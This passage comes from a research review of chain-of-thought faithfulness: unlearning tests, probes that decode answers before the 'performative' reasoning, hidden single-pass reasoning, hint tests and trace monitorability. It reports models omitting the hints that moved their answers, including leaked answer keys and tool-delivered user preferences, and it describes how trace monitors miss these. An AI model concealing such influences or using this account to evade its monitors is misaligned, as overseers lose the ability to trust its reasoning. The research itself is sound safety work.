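A score of 1 counts as faithful. If the model still answers 7.2% to the TV question, the trace scores 0, even if the model used the written multiplication on the original run. A strong enough model could do this sum with or without the written steps. A model that couldn't do the sum and guessed among the five options would also score 0 about one time in five.

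### Making the model unlearn a step

The tests so far change the text but leave the weights alone. If a researcher deletes "metals conduct electricity" from a trace, the model can still recall the fact and use it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the information from the model itself:

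1. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a trace, and keep only the questions where the two answers agree.
2. They split the trace into sentences. For each sentence, they take a fresh copy of the model and train it briefly to make the content words of that sentence less likely.
3. They ask the altered copy the question again, without a trace.

Under this test, a trace counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer. The importance of each sentence is the original model's probability for the original answer minus the altered model's probability for that same answer.

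Tutek and colleagues tried this on four models with up to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Unlearning changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The larger Llama model changed its answer on 39.6% of the ARC-Challenge questions after unlearning and on 16.2% after an inserted mistake. Tutek and colleagues conclude that tests that only change the text may underestimate faithfulness. But on StrategyQA, the Phi-3 model changed its answer on 22.2% of questions after unlearning and on 49.7% after an inserted mistake.

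We would learn little about the TV question from this method. The first two sentences of the trace repeat figures from the question, so the altered model could still read them there. The third is arithmetic, which Tutek and colleagues expect to be harder to unlearn than facts. If the model needed the trace to get the right answer, Tutek and colleagues would probably have excluded the question in the first step. The method therefore leaves out many of the cases where a model most needs to write out its reasoning.

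A changed answer is fairly good evidence if unlearning hasn't damaged the rest of the model. To check for damage, Tutek and colleagues gave each altered copy 20 other questions from the same set, and on average about 95% to 99% of those answers stayed the same. But the chance of an accidental change grows with the number of sentences in the trace. If unlearning one sentence has a 3% chance of changing an answer by accident, a trace with five sentences has about a 14% chance of looking faithful by accident (1 − 0.97⁵).

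An unchanged answer proves much less than a changed one, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have had another valid way to reach the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds on how many traces are faithful. They also found that the sentences that most affected the models' answers were often not the ones that people thought supported the answer. The correlation with people's ratings was only 0.15.

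Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look at every step of the trace as well as the final answer. They work out which earlier steps logically support each later one, and then measure how much the model's prediction of a step depends on earlier text. They call the part that the supporting steps explain D₂ and the rest D₁:

unfaithful share = D₁ ÷ (D₁ + D₂)

In the TV trace, the conclusion should depend on the product. If it also depended heavily on an unrelated remark, D₁ would rise. Some dependence on text outside the stated support may be harmless, such as copying the notation of an earlier step. In the experiments, models were less certain of an answer when it depended more on such text, but this dependence had little consistent connection with whether the answer was right.

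### Reading the answer before the model writes it

*Reasoning Theater*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, combines forced answering with measurements from inside the model. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. They used two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

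- A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations, predicted the answer from the activations so far.
- The model itself gave a forced answer.
- An outside reader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the text so far. It had to say which answer the model was heading towards without solving the question itself, and it could reply that this wasn't clear yet.

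On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were very accurate from the start, while the reader couldn't tell the answer until much later. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in R1's eventual answer before the trace began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, because the text reads like an attempt to find an answer the model already has. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answers were much less accurate at first, and all three methods improved gradually.

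To measure the difference, Boppana and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace. They then average the difference between the slopes of the probe's curve and the reader's, taken at intervals of 5% of the trace. They do the same with forced answers in place of the probe, and call the two averages performativity rates.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
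|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These rates are differences between slopes, so R1's 0.417 doesn't mean that about 42% of its reasoning was for show. A rate of 0 doesn't mean that the reader is as accurate as the probe, because a probe that stayed 30 points ahead throughout would also have a rate of 0. The rates probably also depend on the reader's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it to hold back when unsure, which lowers its accuracy early in the trace and makes the later rise steeper.

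The contrast between easy and hard questions is strong for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU. The GPQA-Diamond rate for GPT-OSS is also less reliable, because the researchers trained the probes only on MMLU and the GPT-OSS probe was right just 51% of the time on GPQA-Diamond.

Smaller models appear to need their traces more, as Lanham and colleagues had found. Boppana and colleagues tested versions of R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MMLU. For the smallest version, the probe's accuracy was close to chance at first and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. But the three largest versions gave similar results, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

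### Backtracking and stopping early

Boppana and colleagues found that R1 wrote "Wait" or otherwise changed direction less often when it already seemed sure of its answer. If its reasoning were all for show, we might expect no such difference. In 215 of the 522 MMLU traces they examined, the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never fell below that. These traces contained about 2 changes of direction per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. Corrections of earlier reasoning were rare in both groups, at 0.1 and 0.3 per 100 steps, and most of the other changes were second thoughts about an earlier step. GPT-OSS showed a similar pattern, with 5.3 changes per 100 steps in confident traces and 9.6 in the others.

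According to the paper's abstract, these changes occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The figures support a weaker claim, since confident traces still contain nearly half as many changes per step. Hard questions may cause both low confidence and more backtracking, so the comparison doesn't show that any particular "Wait" marks a real change.

Some changes of mind in the written reasoning clearly coincide with a change in the probe's prediction. In a question about printing an item in Python 3, R1 at first favoured the answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 it noted the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they compared the timing of such changes across many traces. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider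 within ten steps of a large shift in the probe as at other times, but this wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed a lot with the length of the window.

The probe has a practical use even if it can't explain the backtracking. Software can stop the model once the probe's confidence reaches a set threshold and use the probe's answer. With R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. (The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.) At that rate, a model that scored 90% would score about 87%, which may be acceptable for a cheap chatbot but not for a medical tool.

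### What a decodable answer doesn't prove

A probe can predict a model's answer before that answer is fixed. Similarly, if someone has a hunch that the answer is B and checks it carefully, we could often predict that they will say B, even though the checking is real. A well-calibrated probe that is 90% confident is wrong about one time in ten, and in some of those cases the later reasoning may have changed the answer. Stopping the reasoning early lowers accuracy, which suggests that the rest of the trace sometimes matters.

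A probe may also find a pattern that correlates with the answer but that the model ignores when it answers. In principle, the probe could even combine clues that the model never combines. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training a probe on random labels, which scored about as well as chance. This control is weaker than it sounds, because random labels give a probe nothing useful to learn, even if it could work out real answers by itself.

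Forced answers are better evidence because the model produces them itself. If the probe and the forced answer agree early in the trace, the model probably didn't need the rest of it to reach that answer. To show that the model used the information the probe reads, researchers would have to change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changed.

### Measuring reasoning that never reaches the page

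The most direct way to measure unwritten reasoning is to stop the model from writing any. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* made models answer maths problems immediately, in a single forward pass. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the problems that would take a person about 3.5 minutes, and this time horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times are uncertain because they are Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long a typical entrant in the AIME competition would take.

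In 2026, Redwood Research ran a larger study covering 43 benchmarks and models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It found doubling times of 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject, a range that includes nine months. Some questions test recall of facts, so part of the growth may come from models knowing more rather than reasoning better in a single pass. Even so, unwritten reasoning is improving, so a safety team can't treat an old result as a permanent limit.

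Filler tokens show that some of this reasoning can take place while the model processes meaningless text. In 2024, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks, but warned that larger models might. Redwood Research later measured a six-point gain for Opus 4.5 on competition maths, which suggests that the warning was justified. The gain hardly changed when the researcher removed or reworded the prompt's explanation of the filler, so it probably wasn't just a reaction to that explanation. However, a commenter on Redwood Research's post reported no significant gain for DeepSeek V3.

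Filler can help because the model computes internal states for every token, even meaningless ones. If the filler comes after the problem, the model can work on the problem in those states and use the results when it produces the answer. Filler at the start of the prompt wouldn't help, because the states computed there can't use the problem that comes later. Lanham and colleagues' test with dots therefore has to be repeated for each new model. If the dots improve a model's answers, extra computation may account for part of what its trace seems to contribute.

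Other designs could let models do much more of their reasoning without writing it down. Huginn, the experimental model that changed its answers about the jars and the glow sticks, repeats its internal calculation before writing anything. A model that runs its 50 layers ten times before each token does 500 layers of processing between one readable token and the next. Another approach feeds an internal state back into the model in place of a written word. Researchers couldn't truncate or reword such steps, because they contain no text. The opaque serial depth that Brown-Cohen and his co-authors defined gives a rough measure of how much reasoning a design could hide. Sheffield and colleagues developed a specific version of this measure to support their proposal that AI companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

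### When the explanation differs from the calculation

Anthropic's 2025 circuit study gives an example of a model's explanation that doesn't match how it computed the answer. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route inside the model estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

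The explanation is correct arithmetic but a poor description of what the model did. Claude may have learned to add by one process in training and learned to explain addition from text written by people. The study doesn't show that written reasoning always describes the model's process poorly, because the model gave its explanation after the answer. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15" first, later forward passes could have used the 15. The study also traced a simplified copy of the model, so it may have missed part of the process.

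Newer tools are meant to track such processes while the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which Wang, He and colleagues used in their study of faithfulness. The lens estimates how a small change in an internal state would affect the model's later output, averages this over ordinary text, and translates the result into words. It can therefore suggest which words an internal state makes the model more likely to write, even if the model hasn't written them.

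Wang, He and colleagues trained a detector on these readings. Across five sets of questions, its balanced accuracy averaged about 75% with a Qwen3 model and 74% with Llama 3.1, while the best competing methods averaged 66% and 64%. The detector still misclassifies about a quarter of the traces. The lens is also an average over many texts, so its readings of an unusual state may be wrong.

### Three hypotheses about where reasoning happens

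The evidence so far could fit several accounts of why writing helps. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, sets out three (this is a different Wang):

- Reasoning takes place mainly in the model's internal states, and the text is only a partial report of it.
- Reasoning takes place mainly in the visible text, so that changing what the text says changes the result.
- Most of the benefit comes from additional serial computation, whatever form it takes.

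Wang thinks most experiments change several things at once, so they can't separate these hypotheses. For instance, asking a model to write out its steps adds text and computation and changes its internal states. He proposes an experiment with six versions of each run. The table shows this experiment applied to the TV question.

| Version | What the researcher changes |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
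| Text | The written 24% becomes 20% |
| Control for text | A change of similar length that doesn't affect the sum |
| Internal state | The state that carries the product, replaced with one from a run where the product is 6% |
| Control for internal state | An equally large change to an unrelated state |
| Computation | Extra attempts or search, with no targeted change to the text or the states |

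The second hypothesis is supported if changing the text alters the answer but the control change doesn't. The first is supported if this happens when the internal state is changed instead. If extra computation alone produces most of the improvement seen with the other methods, the third is the best explanation. Wang would also check whether the answer can be read from the internal states before it appears in the text. Boppana and colleagues found this on MMLU, but he considers their result only suggestive to medium-strength evidence for the first hypothesis, because predicting an answer doesn't show what caused it.

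Wang then used three models to test methods based on each hypothesis, with roughly equal amounts of computation. He had predicted beforehand which kind of method would do best on each set of tasks.

| Tasks | Method that did best | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum (school maths) | Changing internal states | 1.9 points |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | Structuring the visible text | 2.3 points |
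| MATH (competition maths) | Adding computation | 3.4 points |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | No clear winner | 0.6 points |

He also compared corrupting the text with corrupting the internal state. On the school maths problems, corrupting the text while preserving the relevant internal state did less harm than the reverse, by 4.9 points. On HotpotQA it did more harm, by 1.9 points. Wang concludes that researchers should study internal states by default, but that the text or the amount of computation can matter more on some tasks.

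This is a reasonable starting point for research, but his experiments are weak support for it. The leads are small and the tables have no error bars. With at most 500 MATH problems, sampling error alone is at least four points either way for each model's score, although comparing methods on the same problems would reduce the uncertainty. The design also favoured the expected winner on HotpotQA, because the model had to write out a plan for finding the facts and its answer depended on that plan.

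Another doubt concerns the budgets, which Wang sets as multiples of the compute used for a direct answer. The winning methods used at most 2.25 times that amount. If a direct answer is just a number, this leaves almost no room to write out a solution, which puts text-based methods at a serious disadvantage. Qwen3-8B reached 88.1% on GSM8K-Platinum with about 1.2 times the compute of a direct answer. An older Qwen model scored only 23% on the original GSM8K when it answered directly, so Wang's result would be remarkable unless his direct answers already included some working.

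The first hypothesis is also hard to refute. Wang objects that people can explain almost any improvement after the fact by more computation. But any text that affects an answer must do so through the model's internal states, so a defender of the first hypothesis could also claim almost any result as support. His comparison of damaged text with damaged states is the best protection against this, because it can support the hypothesis or count against it, and his own data include results of both kinds.

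## Testing whether the written reasoning discloses what moved the answer

A trace can affect a model's answer and still leave out the main reason for it. For example, a model might find the expected answer in a file, build an argument for it, and write down only the argument. Cutting or corrupting that trace could well change the answer, so the trace would look faithful, but its readers wouldn't learn about the file. To find out how often models leave out such influences, researchers plant one and check whether the model mentions it.

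### How the hint test works

The question about TVs, whose right answer is 7.2%, can illustrate this test too:

1. The researcher asks the question normally, and the model answers 7.2%.
2. She asks again with a hint towards a different option, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 15.6%.
3. If the model now answers 15.6%, she keeps the case. Otherwise she drops it.
4. She checks whether the trace mentions the hint or, in stricter versions, credits it with influencing the answer.

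A model that writes "the professor is probably right" has disclosed the influence. A model that misreads 24% as 52% and multiplies it by 30% also gets 15.6%, but its trace gives no sign of why it made that mistake. The result of the test is a simple share:

disclosure rate = switched cases where the trace mentions the hint ÷ all switched cases

Most papers call the disclosure rate the "faithfulness rate", although it covers only one kind of faithfulness. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava gave the professor hint to a small Gemma 3 model on 2,376 school science questions. The model switched to the hinted answer on 1,427 of them, and an automated judge found no acknowledgement of the hint in 1,181 of those traces. The remaining 246 give a disclosure rate of about 17%.

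The formula assumes that the hint caused every switch. But any added text can change a model's answer, and some of those changes will be to the hinted option by chance. If 10 in 100 answers switch to the hinted option, and 2 would have done so after an irrelevant sentence of the same length, then in a fifth of the cases the hint had no influence for the model to disclose. These chance switches hardly matter when a hint changes 1,427 answers, but they could matter when it changes only 69, as black squares next to an option did for the same Gemma model.

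The rate also leaves out how often the hint works. Suppose a hint changes 40 of one model's 100 answers, and the model mentions it 30 times. The same hint changes 4 of another model's answers, and that model mentions it twice. The first model has the better disclosure rate, 75% compared with 50%, but it produced ten misleading traces and the second produced only two. (These numbers are invented.)

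### What the tests have found

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically changed models' answers to difficult reasoning questions, but the models didn't mention them in their explanations.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint with questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved disclosure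 a little at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

Those results covered only two models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models (anyone can download their weights) on 498 questions from the same two benchmarks. The hints changed 10,276 answers, not counting a sixth kind of hint that only reordered the options. By the main measure, the disclosure rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

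Model size explained little of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and OLMo 3.1, had disclosure rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. Young thinks training methods matter more, which is plausible, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish it. The models that wrote the longest traces did not consistently disclose more.

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of the hints in Young's study, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Any of these could make a large difference, so disclosure rates from different papers are a bad basis for choosing between models.

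### When the influence arrives through a tool

In most hint tests, the user's message contains the hint. A model working as an agent also reads emails, files and web pages, which can influence it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether where a hint appears affects whether the model discloses its influence.

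Their questions ask for an opinion, for example on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The model also receives information about the user's own views. This is either a direct summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They then measured three things:

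- the share of answers that follow the user's preference (F)
- among those answers, the share whose trace records a decision to tailor the answer (V)
- the share of all answers that follow the preference without such a record, which is F × (1 − V)

If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and 30 of those 50 traces record the decision, the disclosure rate V is 60%, and 20% of all answers follow the preference without the trace recording the decision. The second figure is useful because, unlike V, it reflects how often answers follow the preference.

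All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. They also recorded it less often when the information came from a tool result than when it came from a user message, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for the larger OLMo model. In every model, the share of answers that followed the preference with no record of the decision was also higher for tool results, by 3 to 21 points.

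Gema and colleagues then told the models to attribute relevant information to its source. This narrowed the gap in unrecorded cases for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven models where it narrowed, the main reason was that they did worse with user messages, which is not an improvement. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points in either direction.

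These results may overstate how often the models hid an influence. Each scenario has two possible sides, and the user holds each equally often, so a model that ignored the user and always argued for the same side would match the user's preference half the time. The measured rates of F were between 43% and 58%. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the information, but some matches could still be coincidences. If tool results influence models less, a larger share of the matches there will be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers also wrote the tool call for the model, so the results may not hold when an agent chooses its own tools.

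### Deciding what counts as a mention

A researcher can't read 10,000 traces, so software has to identify which ones mention the hint. Young used two methods on the same cases. The first searched for telltale phrases, such as a statement of what the professor believes, and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. The second used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning in each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer.

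| Content of the hint | Switched cases | Phrases and panel | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Hidden data about the question include an answer key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
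| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The professor hint has the highest disclosure rate by the phrase search and the second lowest by the Claude judge. This is probably because models often mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. The phrase search counts any such mention, while the Claude judge is supposed to count only the traces that rely on the hint. Both are reasonable things to measure.

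This undermines Young's conclusion that models are worst at disclosing social pressure, such as an expert's opinion, and best at disclosing hints that involve breaking rules. That is true in the last column, but the professor's opinion ranks first in the column before it. Young also describes the models' rankings as stable across the two methods. The top and bottom of the table are fairly stable, but Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the phrase method and seventh by the Claude judge, and the larger OLMo model moves from ninth to third.

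In a separate paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young compared three methods on these 10,276 cases. The overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points. On the professor hint, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. He also found that the choice of method can shift a rate by up to 30 points.

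Two methods can even agree on the overall rate while disagreeing about which traces disclose the hint. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, a small OpenAI model, against their own labels for 100 cases. It agreed with them 80% of the time, which sounds respectable. But only 36% of the traces it labelled as disclosing the hint really did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. These percentages imply roughly the following counts:

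| | Judge: disclosed | Judge: not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| People: disclosed | 5 | 11 |
| People: not disclosed | 9 | 75 |

People found disclosure in 16 traces and the judge found it in 14, but both found it in only five. A judge that always answered "not disclosed" would have matched the people's labels 84% of the time. A judge like the one tested may still give a roughly correct overall rate, but its verdicts on single traces are too unreliable to use.

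It is also misleading to count an empty trace as an explanation that left out the hint, even though the trace doesn't disclose it. With an answer key hidden in the data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model switched its answer on 1,125 of the school science questions, and the judge flagged 1,123 traces for not disclosing the hint. Only 109 of these were usable for a later test, largely because many of the others were empty or contained only end markers.

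Simple word searches can also make the opposite error and count a mention of the hint where there is none. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for hint-related keywords separately in the trace and in the final answer shown to the user. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where the model followed the hint, the keywords appeared in the trace but not in the answer, and in 0.5% they appeared only in the answer. But the keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "evaluation" and "sequence", so a trace about a DNA sequence could count as mentioning a visual-pattern hint. Traces are also much longer than answers, so they are more likely to match by accident.

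Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss. GPT-OSS-120B used the keywords in 93% of its traces and none of its 819 final answers. The omission needn't be deceptive, since final answers are usually brief and nobody had asked these models to list their influences there. But a monitor should read the trace if it can, because the final answer leaves out most of the relevant evidence.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

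Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often fail to mention hints, but argue that this doesn't prove their traces unfaithful. A transformer spreads its computation over many internal states, so any explanation in words has to leave most of it out. On their view, a trace that omits the hint is incomplete, but may still describe part of the process accurately. They don't claim that all traces are faithful.

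They first reproduced the usual result. With three models of up to 8 billion parameters, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint, the test flagged at least 80% of the switched cases as unfaithful. For two larger models, the figure was as low as 65%. They then examined the flagged traces in three other ways.

First, they ran two of the tests that check whether the answer depends on the trace. One replaces the trace with dots, and the other makes the model unlearn the trace's steps. The results varied widely. For the smallest Llama model with the professor hint on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, 16 of 54 flagged traces counted as faithful under the dots test, and 32 of the 34 traces that the unlearning test could assess counted as faithful under that test. For Gemma on StrategyQA, none of the 83 flagged traces counted as faithful under either test.

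This shows that the tests measure different things, but it doesn't show that the hint test was wrong about the flagged traces. If the model that misread 24% as 52% really used that figure, removing its trace might well change the answer. The trace would then pass the dots test even though it left out the professor's influence. Some of the examples Zaman and Srivastava give look much like this. In one, a model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be free of obstructions, and so reaches the hinted answer.

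Other work suggests that faithfulness isn't a single property. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do better on one of four tests that alter the trace, then measured their scores on the others. Training on one test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons with one set of questions and 51 of 72 with a second. They left out hint tests because the results depend too much on how researchers decide whether a trace mentions the hint.

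### Sampling until the model mentions the hint

The second argument uses repeated sampling. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 traces for each question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. They then calculated faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k such traces mentions the hint. The formula is the same as for pass@k, but it counts traces that mention the hint instead of correct answers.

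With the professor hint, faithful@16 reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma and stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. With black squares or a hidden answer key, the curves for the small models were mostly flat. Among the larger models, Qwen3-32B improved under all three hints, most of all with the professor hint. The authors conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, because more attempts bring out the missing information. They think the flat curves have a different cause, since random variation in disclosure should produce similar growth for every hint.

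This is the weakest part of their case. The chance of at least one success can't fall as the number of attempts rises, so an upward curve would appear under either explanation. If each trace independently has a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.866¹⁶, or about 0.9. If each trace has a 0.1% chance, the chance for 16 is about 0.016, which looks flat on a graph. A difference in how often models mention each hint is therefore enough to produce both the rising curve and the flat one.

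A faithful@16 of 0.9 can occur even when 87% of individual traces leave out the hint. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but a user normally reads only one trace.

Drawing more samples also doesn't test whether the model needed more space, since each new trace can be as short as the last. Giving models more space has had mixed results. Gema and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort made OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models record their decisions more often, but didn't clearly reduce unrecorded cases in DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chen and colleagues found that the traces that omit the hint tend to be the longer ones, which we would not expect if lack of space were the main problem.

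### How much of the hint's effect passes through the trace

Their third argument is stronger. Some people suspect that models pick the hinted answer and then write a justification that has no effect on it. Zaman and Srivastava tested this with causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect a hint has through the trace from the effect it has directly. They took traces that never mention the hint and combined them with questions in different ways. In this invented example, the model's probability of giving the hinted answer changes as follows:

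| Question | Trace | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 35% |

The direct effect is the second row minus the first, or 20 points. The indirect effect is the third row minus the first, or 25 points. In the third row, the model has no access to the hint, so any increase must come from the hint's effect on the trace.

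With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the traces did affect the answers. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was a hidden answer key, which a model can copy, while the indirect effect was usually larger with the black squares. For Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the answer key was negative, meaning the trace made the hinted answer less likely.

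However, the trace may affect the model's answer only because it states one. Traces often end with a sentence like "so the answer is B", and a model given that sentence will probably choose B whatever argument comes before it. Removing the stated conclusion would help test this.

Even when the written argument affects the answer, the trace may be misleading and not merely incomplete. For example, a hint may lead a model to write a bad argument, which then leads it to the wrong answer. If the trace omits the hint, it misleads the reader about where the answer came from. Similarly, a doctor might prescribe a drug because its maker paid her, but record only the patient's symptoms. The symptoms may be real and she may have considered them, but she left out what changed her decision.

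Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. According to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez, Wu and colleagues think traces are useful for communication and for spotting unwanted behaviour, but that nobody should rely on them alone, because they may be unfaithful. They also call for extra verification and for causal methods that tie an explanation to the model's internal workings. Zaman and Srivastava recommend much the same, so the two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest.

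Researchers still differ over how much to conclude from an omitted hint. Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test puts one influence above all the others a trace could have mentioned. That objection would be fair if the influence were arbitrary, but researchers select cases where adding the hint changed the answer. Someone refused a loan needs to know what the decision depended on, and a trace that leaves this out fails as an explanation. The trace may still help a researcher who wants to know which steps the model used, as long as she doesn't treat it as a complete list.

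### Whether an unfaithful trace can still be useful

A safety team may only want to know whether a model is cheating on tests or planning to deceive a user, which doesn't necessarily require a full explanation. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can detect or predict the behaviour of interest. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued for judging traces by monitorability instead of faithfulness, and METR researchers argued that unfaithful traces can still be informative.

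How informative reasoning traces are depends on the decision they are used for. The same traces could be good enough to discover a bad habit but useless for blocking each bad action. Suppose a model uses leaked answers in 30% of its runs, and its traces mention this in a quarter of those runs and never mention it falsely. A mention then proves that the model used a leaked answer. But if the trace doesn't mention one, the chance that the model used one falls only from 30% to about 24%, so the omission is almost worthless as evidence that it didn't. A team that reads traces from 20 runs in which the model used leaked answers, however, has a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.75²⁰), if the runs are independent.

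A simple hint may also be an unusually hard case for a monitor, because a model can copy "the answer is B" without any written reasoning. If the hint gave the answer as the fifth digit of the product of two five-digit numbers, most models would have to write out the multiplication to use it, and a reader would see it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that a sufficiently difficult task forces a model to reveal its reasoning. Their argument is reassuring about elaborate plans but less so about small biases, and models are becoming able to work out more without writing.

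Gema and colleagues tested how much a trace helps a monitor detect answers tailored to the user, on tasks that may need little reasoning. The monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, read transcripts and scored how far each answer had been tailored. It scored a randomly chosen tailored answer above a randomly chosen untailored one 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the trace to the rest of the transcript improved this figure by only 1 to 2 points when the information about the user was in their message, and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. For an older monitor, GPT-4o-mini, the trace added 2 to 3 points in every condition. Some answers labelled as tailored may have matched the user's view by coincidence, which would lower the measured performance of even a perfect monitor.

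### Legibility and coverage

Developers also need a cheap way to notice if traces become harder to read from one model to the next. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose two scores from 0 to 4, both assigned by a language model. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question can follow the trace. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. The scoring instructions illustrate the difference with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4, so that the longest side is 5:

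| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| Names Pythagoras's theorem and works through the sum | 4 | 4 |
| The same reasoning in German, after a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Says only that it must compute √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Works through the sum without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Describes clouds and birdsong that spell out the sum | 2 | 2 |

Emmons and colleagues score only hard tasks, where the model probably needs to write out its reasoning, and only correct answers, because a confused model writes traces that are hard to follow. They checked the scorer by damaging good traces, for example by encoding them or deleting an important step, and the score meant to detect that damage fell each time.

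The five models tested scored very high on both measures. Legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and coverage from 95.3% for Qwen3 to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the five, did the scoring, but using Gemini 2.5 Flash instead gave similar results. The few traces that scored low on coverage included some in which Qwen3 hid a guess at a crucial step.

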